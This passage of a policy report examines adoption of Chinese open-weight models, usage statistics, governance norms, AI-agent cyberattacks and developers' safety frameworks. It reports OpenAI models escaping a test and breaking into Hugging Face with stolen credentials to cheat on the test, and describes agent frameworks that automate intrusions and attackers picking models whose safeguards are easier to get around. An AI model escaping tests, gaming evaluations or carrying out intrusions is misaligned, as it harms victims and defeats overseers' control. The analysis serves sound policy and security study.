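About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They also compared models of similar size. Among large general models, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times the target for their size, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. The Chinese lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence about adoption of the models that worry UK AISI and CAISI, because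 a model small enough for a laptop probably can't carry out a long attack on a company network.

Derivatives, models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another model, are better evidence that developers are building on a model. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the basis of 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen alone accounted for 69%, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai contributed very little.

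This measure relies on uploaders to name the model they adapted, and it leaves out models that companies adapt and keep private. The total also depends on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. A looser definition may also explain why Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, when Hugging Face counted 151,448.

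### OpenRouter and business spending

OpenRouter is a marketplace that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and have had more than 30% every week since 8 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that they received about 48% of requests in the week of 5 to 11 October, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

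The lead looks much larger in tokens. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones in the same week. These figures omit about 66 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled that week, evidently because they cover only the most-used models.

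The most recent figures have the same problem. etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion of 252 trillion tokens between 23 and 29 November, 11.9 times as many as American models. The Chinese and American totals again cover only models in the ranking. If American models processed all the remaining tokens, the Chinese share would still be 66%, but the ratio would fall to about 1.9 to 1.

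A single version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion of those tokens, many of which probably involved little new work. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that about 90% of V4.1 Flash's volume in September came from cache reads, in which a host reuses text it has already processed. If a coding agent sends the same long file 50 times, the token count includes it 50 times, although the host charges very little for the repeats.

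OpenRouter's customers are also probably more sensitive to price than other buyers, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the data exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude therefore don't appear in the data.

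Chinese models account for about 60% of the tokens that US companies use on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. But *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a business payments company, showing that only 6.1% of its customers that bought AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI.

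Ramp's figure counts businesses rather than volume, includes platforms that also offer American open models, and would miss a company that runs Qwen on its own machines. It is still better evidence of what ordinary American businesses do. Ramp's lead economist found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. So, at least as of last summer, the two companies had not suffered the kind of loss that made the developer in the earlier invented example give up its safeguards.

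### How much cheaper they are

DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charges $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, Dong-A Ilbo reports. These list prices are about 13 and 27 times DeepSeek's, but this again compares a cheap model with more capable ones. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models are usually 60 to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder. The difference in cost per completed task can be larger or smaller than the difference in token prices, as UK AISI's per-task figures showed, because some models need far more tokens than others.

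Low prices don't necessarily mean that Chinese developers are selling at a loss to win influence. A UBS survey described by Yicai Global found gross margins mostly between 20% and 40%, but gross margins leave out much of the cost of research and training. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report that Nolan cites, so today's prices may depend partly on investors' willingness to keep funding losses.

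### Who builds on the models, and why

Some adopters are national projects. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, a Japanese laboratory with Geniac funding, used Qwen for its model. So did the developers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

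Japan and Singapore both adopted the Seoul Declaration in 2024, so a government can evidently use Chinese weights without rejecting the norms agreed there. Their projects faced the very high cost of training a large model from scratch. A team that wants a model for Japanese or Southeast Asian languages can save most of that cost by adapting someone else's.

Companies often mention price. The Decoder reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive said this saved millions. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler tasks and American models for harder ones, according to Realtid's *Företag i väst väljer kinesisk AI*. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had developed from Qwen.

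Local control is another attraction. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* quotes a security researcher who says that companies running the weights on their own infrastructure have more say over where their data stay and how they customise the model. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) reports that an executive at the software company SmartBear also worried that a closed developer might launch a competing product.

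In June 2026, the United States ordered a halt to foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, citing national security. The order lasted only weeks, but it showed foreign businesses that the US government could cut off a service they relied on. Realtid reports that the restrictions raised concern about dependence on a single supplier or country. Siemens, for example, uses American, Chinese and French models to avoid such dependence.

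The Chinese models had already passed the American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, before the order, so it can't explain why they became popular. The order may have sped up their spread afterwards, but no published figure separates its effect from that of price or of new releases such as Kimi K3.

Safeguards on closed models can push legitimate users towards open-weight ones. When OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack, according to ITPro. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, later warned that safeguards on closed models can stop defenders from investigating an attack in progress. It advised organisations to have a tested open-weight model ready. Developers of closed models could reduce the demand for open-weight models by giving verified defenders wider access.

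Most of what is publicly known about motives comes from interviews and company announcements. These probably overrepresent enthusiasts, since a company that tried Qwen and went back to Claude has less reason to announce it. Kulp quotes PwC's chief AI engineer, who sees great interest among clients but no use "at scale". Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to study how organisations deploy the models. A representative survey of firms and government agencies, including those that decided against Chinese models, would be a good start.

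### Whether rules come with the weights

Some Chinese commentators expect the adoption of Chinese models to bring influence over rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a June 2026 article making this argument by Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei. Zhang and Xu argue that if China offers powerful open-weight models as a public good, other countries will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

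Semafor reports that Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, regardless of who made the model. On that view, a German bank that runs Qwen in Frankfurt has imported only a file and can keep its own rules.

Each argument fits some rules better than others:

| Rule or safeguard | Who decides if the customer uses the developer's service | Who decides if the customer runs the weights |
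|---|---|---|
| What goes into the training data | The developer | The developer, although the customer can train the model further |
| Which dangers to test for before release | The developer | The developer, although the customer can run more tests on its copy |
| What the model refuses | The developer | The developer at first, then anyone able to alter the weights |
| Filters, records of use and bans | The developer | The customer |
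| Where data go | The developer, within the law | The customer, within the law |
| Access to the next version | The developer and its government | The developer and its government |

As a middle course, a customer can rent the model from an independent host. More than 40 hosts offer DeepSeek's most-used model through OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The same model can therefore run under dozens of policies on filtering and data.

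Sacks is right about data and monitoring, but moving a model to a trusted server doesn't make up for careless work before its release. If a developer never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons, the bank in Frankfurt can test its own copy, but it can't stop others from using their copies.

Zhang's argument is more plausible for technical standards. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. Developers who have built their tools around Qwen may then prefer file formats and software that suit its next version. Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* reports that Chinese industry observers already see China "setting standards" in this field. Setting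 technical standards could earn Alibaba a lot of money without changing any country's view of when a model is too dangerous to publish.

An earlier case counts against the claim that governance norms travel with the models. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama models, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and then replaced them with their own. American technology spread widely in China, but there is little sign that American ideas about AI governance came with it. In a more recent example, Japan's government helped pay for models built on DeepSeek and Qwen, while its AI Safety Institute tested Z.ai's models with an American benchmark.

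Customers can also influence suppliers. Cheung and Wang report that Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because people there wouldn't accept a service run by a Chinese company. American distrust helped make a Chinese developer more open, although publishing weights was not what the Seoul negotiators were seeking.

Zhang's mechanism also lacks an obvious means of enforcement. The EU can shut a company out of its market, but a Chinese developer can't take anything away from a user who has already downloaded its model, though it can withhold the next version. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese officials have discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A country that had built its public services on Qwen might accept conditions in return for continued access. Chinese rules could spread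 this way, but only if China became less open with its models than it is now.

### What WAICO offers

China now has an organisation that could negotiate such conditions. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. The UN secretary-general attended. WAICO's stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" between developing countries and others. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched to finance development, and say that WAICO's main offer is access to models.

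Chatham House thinks China wants WAICO to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms. It also observes that both governments are arguing about who may have AI models, with little attention to what the models do. Neither Chatham House nor Cheung and Wang describe any test, risk threshold or duty to report incidents that WAICO's members must accept. In Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for human control of AI. Most Bletchley signatories would share that principle, but it doesn't specify what a developer should check before a release.

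So far, WAICO mainly offers access, and its members can join without giving up the norms agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. That could change. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun to draft rules for how developers release and reuse open models, and warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. If WAICO later recommended those rules to its members, their effect on safety would depend on whether they included tests for dangerous capabilities.

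### Countries outside the negotiations

Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so rich countries did not write the existing norms entirely by themselves. But more than 140 members of the United Nations took no part in the Seoul statement, even counting all the countries that the EU represented as participants. Developers made the more detailed company commitments, and the countries that would mainly be customers had no vote on them.

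Open weights have clear advantages for governments in that position. Hugging Face points out that a public institution can adapt a model to local data under its own laws and run it on domestic hardware. The June order made it easy to understand why it matters that no foreign government can later withdraw the copy. Price also matters more where budgets are small. Rai reports that Alibaba already distributes Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa.

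These countries also benefit less from some safety norms. A restricted release like Claude Mythos Preview's mainly protects the organisations that get early access. A hospital system in a country without any such organisation benefits only indirectly, when a foreign supplier fixes a product it uses. If the norm also delays an open model the hospital system wanted, the country's government could reasonably question what the country gains from the norm.

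Poor countries can still gain from safety rules. A poor country with few security specialists may suffer more from cheap cyberattacks than a rich one, and a pandemic caused with a model's help would endanger people everywhere. Access and safety also conflict less than the download totals suggest, because most tracked downloads are of small models, and a rule that delayed only the most dangerous large models would not affect them. Few institutions in poor countries could run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, and for those that rent it, the host can provide filters and monitoring. This argument will weaken if small models become capable of serious attacks.

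A government's absence from Seoul doesn't show whether it supports or opposes the thresholds, and a ministry that chooses Qwen because it is cheap hasn't taken a position on biological-weapons tests. The norms' sponsors can claim fairly broad agreement on general principles such as testing and human control, but they have a much weaker claim to speak for other countries on where to set a red line or how long poorer users should wait for a model. WAICO has the same problem, because its 29 founders are about 15% of the UN's members.

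The UN dialogue, with 163 countries in Geneva, has a better claim to represent them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that critics who feel unfairly treated tend to turn against a norm itself. If that is right, a proposal to delay dangerous models would probably win more support if it came with affordable access to safer ones and early help for defenders in countries without AI laboratories.

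## Recorded misuse and the question of added risk

Attackers have used Chinese open-weight models in real attacks, and by autumn 2026 security companies and governments were regularly describing such cases. Their reports from 2026 usually give stronger evidence about the harm than about whether the attackers would have done less without the model.

### DeepSeek and the Vapor Panda campaign

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that the American security company CrowdStrike described in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group that it links to China. The group used ARTEX, free software that lets a language model plan a break-in, divide the work among several agents and run the commands. In the 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX control server attacked more than 200 organisations in at least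 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points.

CrowdStrike had unusually direct evidence. It recovered transcripts of the agents' work from the control server, which intermittently exposed the attackers' files, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

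How much damage the attackers did is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed that they had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a back door. It also told reporters that about 140 of the targets had been compromised, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) notes that this number includes intrusions in which the company had only moderate confidence. The victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny points out that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from any government or victim.

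Coverage of the campaign also doesn't specify where the model ran. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, the failure would be in monitoring and would have little to do with open weights. If the group ran its own copy, or rented one from a careless host, the campaign illustrates the control a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published an account of a largely automated attack on Taiwan's government. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Dream had found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. Over roughly four days in early July, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

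CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used open-source AI "models", but Dream identified open-source agent software, two projects called Hermes and OpenClaw. Such software can usually work with a closed model too. TechRadar notes that Dream's report does not identify the model, and that the report's summary describes installed back doors, while in the detailed account the victim's login controls blocked one.

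On 13 August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack without blaming any country, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* reports that the ministry dated the start to 20 July. But that is later than the events Dream described. The case is good evidence that agents can attack a government with little supervision, but it can't be evidence about open weights until someone identifies the model.

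### The British warning

After looking at many incidents together, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attack software had become widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without permission, so an attacker can use a model without an account in their own name.

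The NCSC described the harm only in general terms. Some services became unavailable and attackers breached some systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

The NCSC's explanation listed open models and resold access as alternatives and did not estimate the share of each. Martin's article names six attack frameworks that the NCSC had identified, with ARTEX the main one, but it names no AI model, Chinese or otherwise. The warning therefore supports the claim that open models contribute to attacks, but it does not show how much they contribute.

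The timing of the rise in attacks also reveals little about its cause. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October up to the time of its report. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, shortly before the rise, but Google's researchers also began to see ARTEX in attacks late that month, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. New models, new attack software and investigators who had learned what to look for could each account for part of the increase.

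### Measuring added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to think about such cases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, with closed models and older technology such as search engines as the baseline. Their framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
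3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research and found that most studies had skipped some of its steps. In 2024 they saw little evidence that open models made it much easier to find software flaws automatically, partly because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They found stronger evidence that open models added to the risk of fake intimate images of real people. The models they wrote about could not have run a campaign like Vapor Panda's, so their conclusion on cyberattacks is out of date, but the framework's questions still apply.

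### Would the attackers have managed anyway?

Vapor Panda had been breaking into governments and think tanks since 2021, but CrowdStrike had never seen it use AI tools for intrusions before the October campaign. The techniques in that campaign were familiar. At one government body, the attackers relied on keys from a 2022 file, and those keys had probably never been changed. So the group would very likely have got into some of the same places without AI.

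Without ARTEX, the group would probably have broken into fewer targets, and more slowly. A CrowdStrike executive quoted by The Vanguard USA said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is almost 40 times as many commands, but not 40 times as many break-ins, because agents try many things that fail. The group also moved into sectors it had not been seen attacking before, including pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy.

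The NCSC made a similar distinction. It found that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker, but said the frameworks still give an uplift because they search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run. The added risk is that defenders face more attacks and have less time to react. The NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and for now the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily. This answer to step five is fairly reassuring for well-run organisations, but less so for a small ministry or school with no security staff.

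The evidence above compares attacks that use AI with attacks that don't. Showing that open weights add risk also requires comparing DeepSeek with closed models. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, iTnews reports, so the software did not require DeepSeek. The best evidence on why attackers choose DeepSeek comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the firm's chief analyst said Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around. This is close to direct evidence that those safeguards lead attackers to use DeepSeek instead. TeamT5 also found that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, although it could not always tell which model they used.

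OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Chinese hackers might prefer DeepSeek for the same reasons as other Chinese users. Evidence that criminals in countries such as Brazil or Romania had switched from closed models would be a better test.

Price also matters. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At October's list prices, before discounts for repeated text, that would cost about $210 with DeepSeek's cheapest model and $5,600 with Claude Opus 5.5. A government can afford either. If all 200 targets had needed as many tokens, which is surely an overestimate, the totals would be $42,000 and $1.1 million, and that difference would matter to a criminal gang. Resold or stolen access would narrow the gap.

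TeamT5's findings also suggest that attackers weigh price as well as capability when choosing an open-weight model. As of August, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. How many months the best open models trail the best closed ones may therefore matter less to these groups than the price of a model that is good enough.

A third comparison is with other open-weight models. If DeepSeek had published nothing, Vapor Panda could have tried Qwen, GLM or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Measured this way, the marginal risk of any one release is often small, and every developer can truthfully say so. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If, for illustration, each new model let attackers do 5% more harm than the last, ten releases would raise the total by 63%, although each developer's contribution would look small.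 Marginal risk is useful for judging whether one more release matters, but a government deciding on a norm for all releases needs to compare the present with a world in which developers had held back the whole series.

ARTEX raises the same problem. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

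Some of the most prominent incidents of 2026 involved closed American models. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that one of them was looking for secret information to cheat on the test, and combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to get it. Nobody had asked for the attack, so the incident is an example of a developer failing to control its models, not evidence of which models criminals prefer. But it shows that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent a serious breach.

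Hackers have also deliberately used closed models. NDTV reports that a group called Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company, and that a firm selling hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Both cases are evidence that these attackers did not need open weights, though stricter safeguards may have made them work harder.

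Hugging Face found an open-weight model useful in its defence. Its staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading models on commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

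The test of marginal risk also applies to benefits. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would probably have finished the investigation by hand and learned the intruder's full path some days later. A capable American open-weight model might have worked equally well, because the company needed a model without someone else's filters. Wider access for verified defenders could also have solved the problem, although the data would still have left the company's systems. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

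### Which incidents become public

Comparing how often open and closed models appear in recorded incidents would show very little, because misuse of the two comes to light in different ways.

The developer of a closed model can see its customers' requests. Anthropic, for instance, detected and disrupted an espionage operation that used its model, then published a detailed report, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The security company Sophos, in *AI Security 2026* (2026), adds that signs of AI assistance are often missing from investigators' data, so AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any company can prove.

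The Hugging Face breach illustrates the difference. On 16 July the company still did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. If a criminal had carried out the breach with a private copy of an open-weight model, there might have been nobody who could identify the model.

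Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and self-hosted open models in another 100. If 30% of the closed-model attacks and 5% of the open-model attacks become public with the model named, readers will see 30 cases against 5 and conclude that closed models are misused six times as often.

Other biases make open-weight models look worse than they are. Reporters may write that attackers used open-source models when investigators have identified only open-source agent software, as happened with Taiwan. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and a Chinese group using a Chinese model gets a lot of attention in Washington. The developer of a closed model also decides which cases of misuse to publish, and it can miss others. When access is resold, the developer sees the reseller's account and may never learn who used the model.

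Investigators have often identified the model only because the attackers were careless. Vapor Panda left its server exposed, and the firm that consulted ChatGPT kept thousands of screenshots on a public drive. More careful groups, which are the most likely to have moved to private copies, are missing from the record. Incident reports would be far more useful if they routinely included which model the attackers used, how investigators identified it, and whether it ran on the developer's service, a rented host or the attackers' own machines.

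### Biological misuse

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using an open-weight model to make or release a biological weapon. This is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks have always been rare and someone who asked a private copy of a model for help and then gave up would leave no record. Governments can learn from hundreds of cyberattacks, but they would have to act before the first biological attack of this kind, relying on tests and judgement.

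The tests so far provide little evidence about added risk. Kapoor and colleagues objected in 2024 that much of the early research on AI and biological weapons did not check whether the same information was already on the internet. In a RAND experiment that year, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and expert ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups. Models were much weaker then, so the result can't be applied to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. CAISI's biology questions tested only whether GLM-5.2 would answer, so they don't show whether its answers would help a novice more than a search engine or a closed model would.

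## How American and European developers and governments responded to the competition

Written policies are better evidence than attack records of whether the companies and governments that accepted safety norms have since loosened them because of cheap foreign rivals. Several leading companies have described in their policies what they would do if a competitor were less careful. Attack records help to show whether open-weight models bypass the norms, but not whether companies or governments have loosened them.

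### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and "Critical" if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

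The April 2025 version also covers the possibility that another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has changed the situation, and it must meet three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
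- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

The promise to remain more protective means little if the rival publishes its weights, because users can then alter the model and run it privately, and almost any filter on a hosted model would be more protective than that. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most.

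The earlier displacement example shows how that condition might work. In it, 40% of 1,000 malicious attempts moved to an unguarded model, closed models blocked 95% of the rest, and total harm was 310. If closed models blocked only 80%, harm would rise to 400, so an honest assessment would rule out weakening the safeguards. If every attacker had already moved, weaker safeguards would add no harm. OpenAI would need to know how many attackers still use closed models, and nobody has published a good estimate.

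Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly announced using the clause, which is fairly good evidence that it has not formally done so, since the clause requires an announcement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may have come close to triggering it, because one of the High thresholds is automating the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws. GLM-5.3 found such flaws in a browser engine, though with help from Anthropic's researchers.

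Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce when it does this, so outsiders might not notice if a Chinese release had affected the result.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026.

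The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely, so it withdrew the pledge in anticipation.

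The pledge had always been weaker than it looked, because it contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace the clause through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI recklessly. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. DeepSeek released R1 three months later, so alarm over R1 can't explain the wider clause.

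Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from looser requirements and will do more if competitors do too, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The new policy weakens requirements for future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, which is now only recommended.

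Whether this counts as defection depends on how seriously one took the original promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such company pledges worthless. Williams and Freund view the new policy more favourably because it adds regular risk reports and public safety goals, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

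An appendix to Anthropic's current policy links the company's conduct to that of its rivals. It applies to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors at or near that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

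Neither promise would apply if even one capable rival had weak safeguards. A Chinese or American developer that ignored the norms could therefore release Anthropic from a duty to wait. The threshold is so high that current open-weight models probably don't meet it yet. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it writes in its log of policy updates that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

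### Comparisons with rivals at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* states that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A February 2025 post had already called security against theft a collective-action problem (Google DeepMind, 2025). These passages could be used to justify doing less, but unlike OpenAI's clause, they don't provide a procedure for lowering safeguards.

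Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* compares each frontier model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', to anticipate risks and choose tests. As foreign open-weight models improve, a new Meta model will look less unusual. But Meta's thresholds depend on how much its model would contribute to a catastrophe, so a dangerous rival doesn't by itself make a dangerous Meta model acceptable.

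### The American turn towards open models

The American government changed its position on open weights soon after R1. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and in July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan treated open models as a strategic asset, according to The Decoder. In August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight release in almost six years.

Meinhardt and colleagues write, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, that DeepSeek and later Chinese releases "likely played a pivotal role in expanding the willingness to accept the risks" of open-weight development. The order of events fits this judgment but doesn't establish what the government and OpenAI would have done without R1.

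OpenAI still tested gpt-oss before publishing it, delaying the release in July to run more safety tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous an altered copy could be. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, whether open or closed, and released it. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have since appeared.

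Özcan and colleagues object that the existing models used for comparison keep changing, and that no outsider supervised OpenAI's decision. Chinese models could have influenced the release by giving OpenAI a commercial reason to publish weights and by being among the existing models that made another release look acceptable. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

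OpenAI accepted the risk of publishing model weights, which it had avoided for years, but it kept to the norm of testing first. Under its framework, publishing weights may require a new assessment, and fine-tuning is given as an example of how to test such a model.

Meta has linked its plans to Chinese competition more openly. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models, and announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described open American models as essential to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the US government to remove obstacles for American ones.

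This is unusually direct evidence of foreign competition as a stated motive, but Meta had other motives too. Nolan notes that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wanted to reassure investors. Meta had also been publishing its Llama models since 2023, long before R1. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Meta planned in April to check that open versions of its new models would not add new levels of safety risk.

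### Where the rules became stricter

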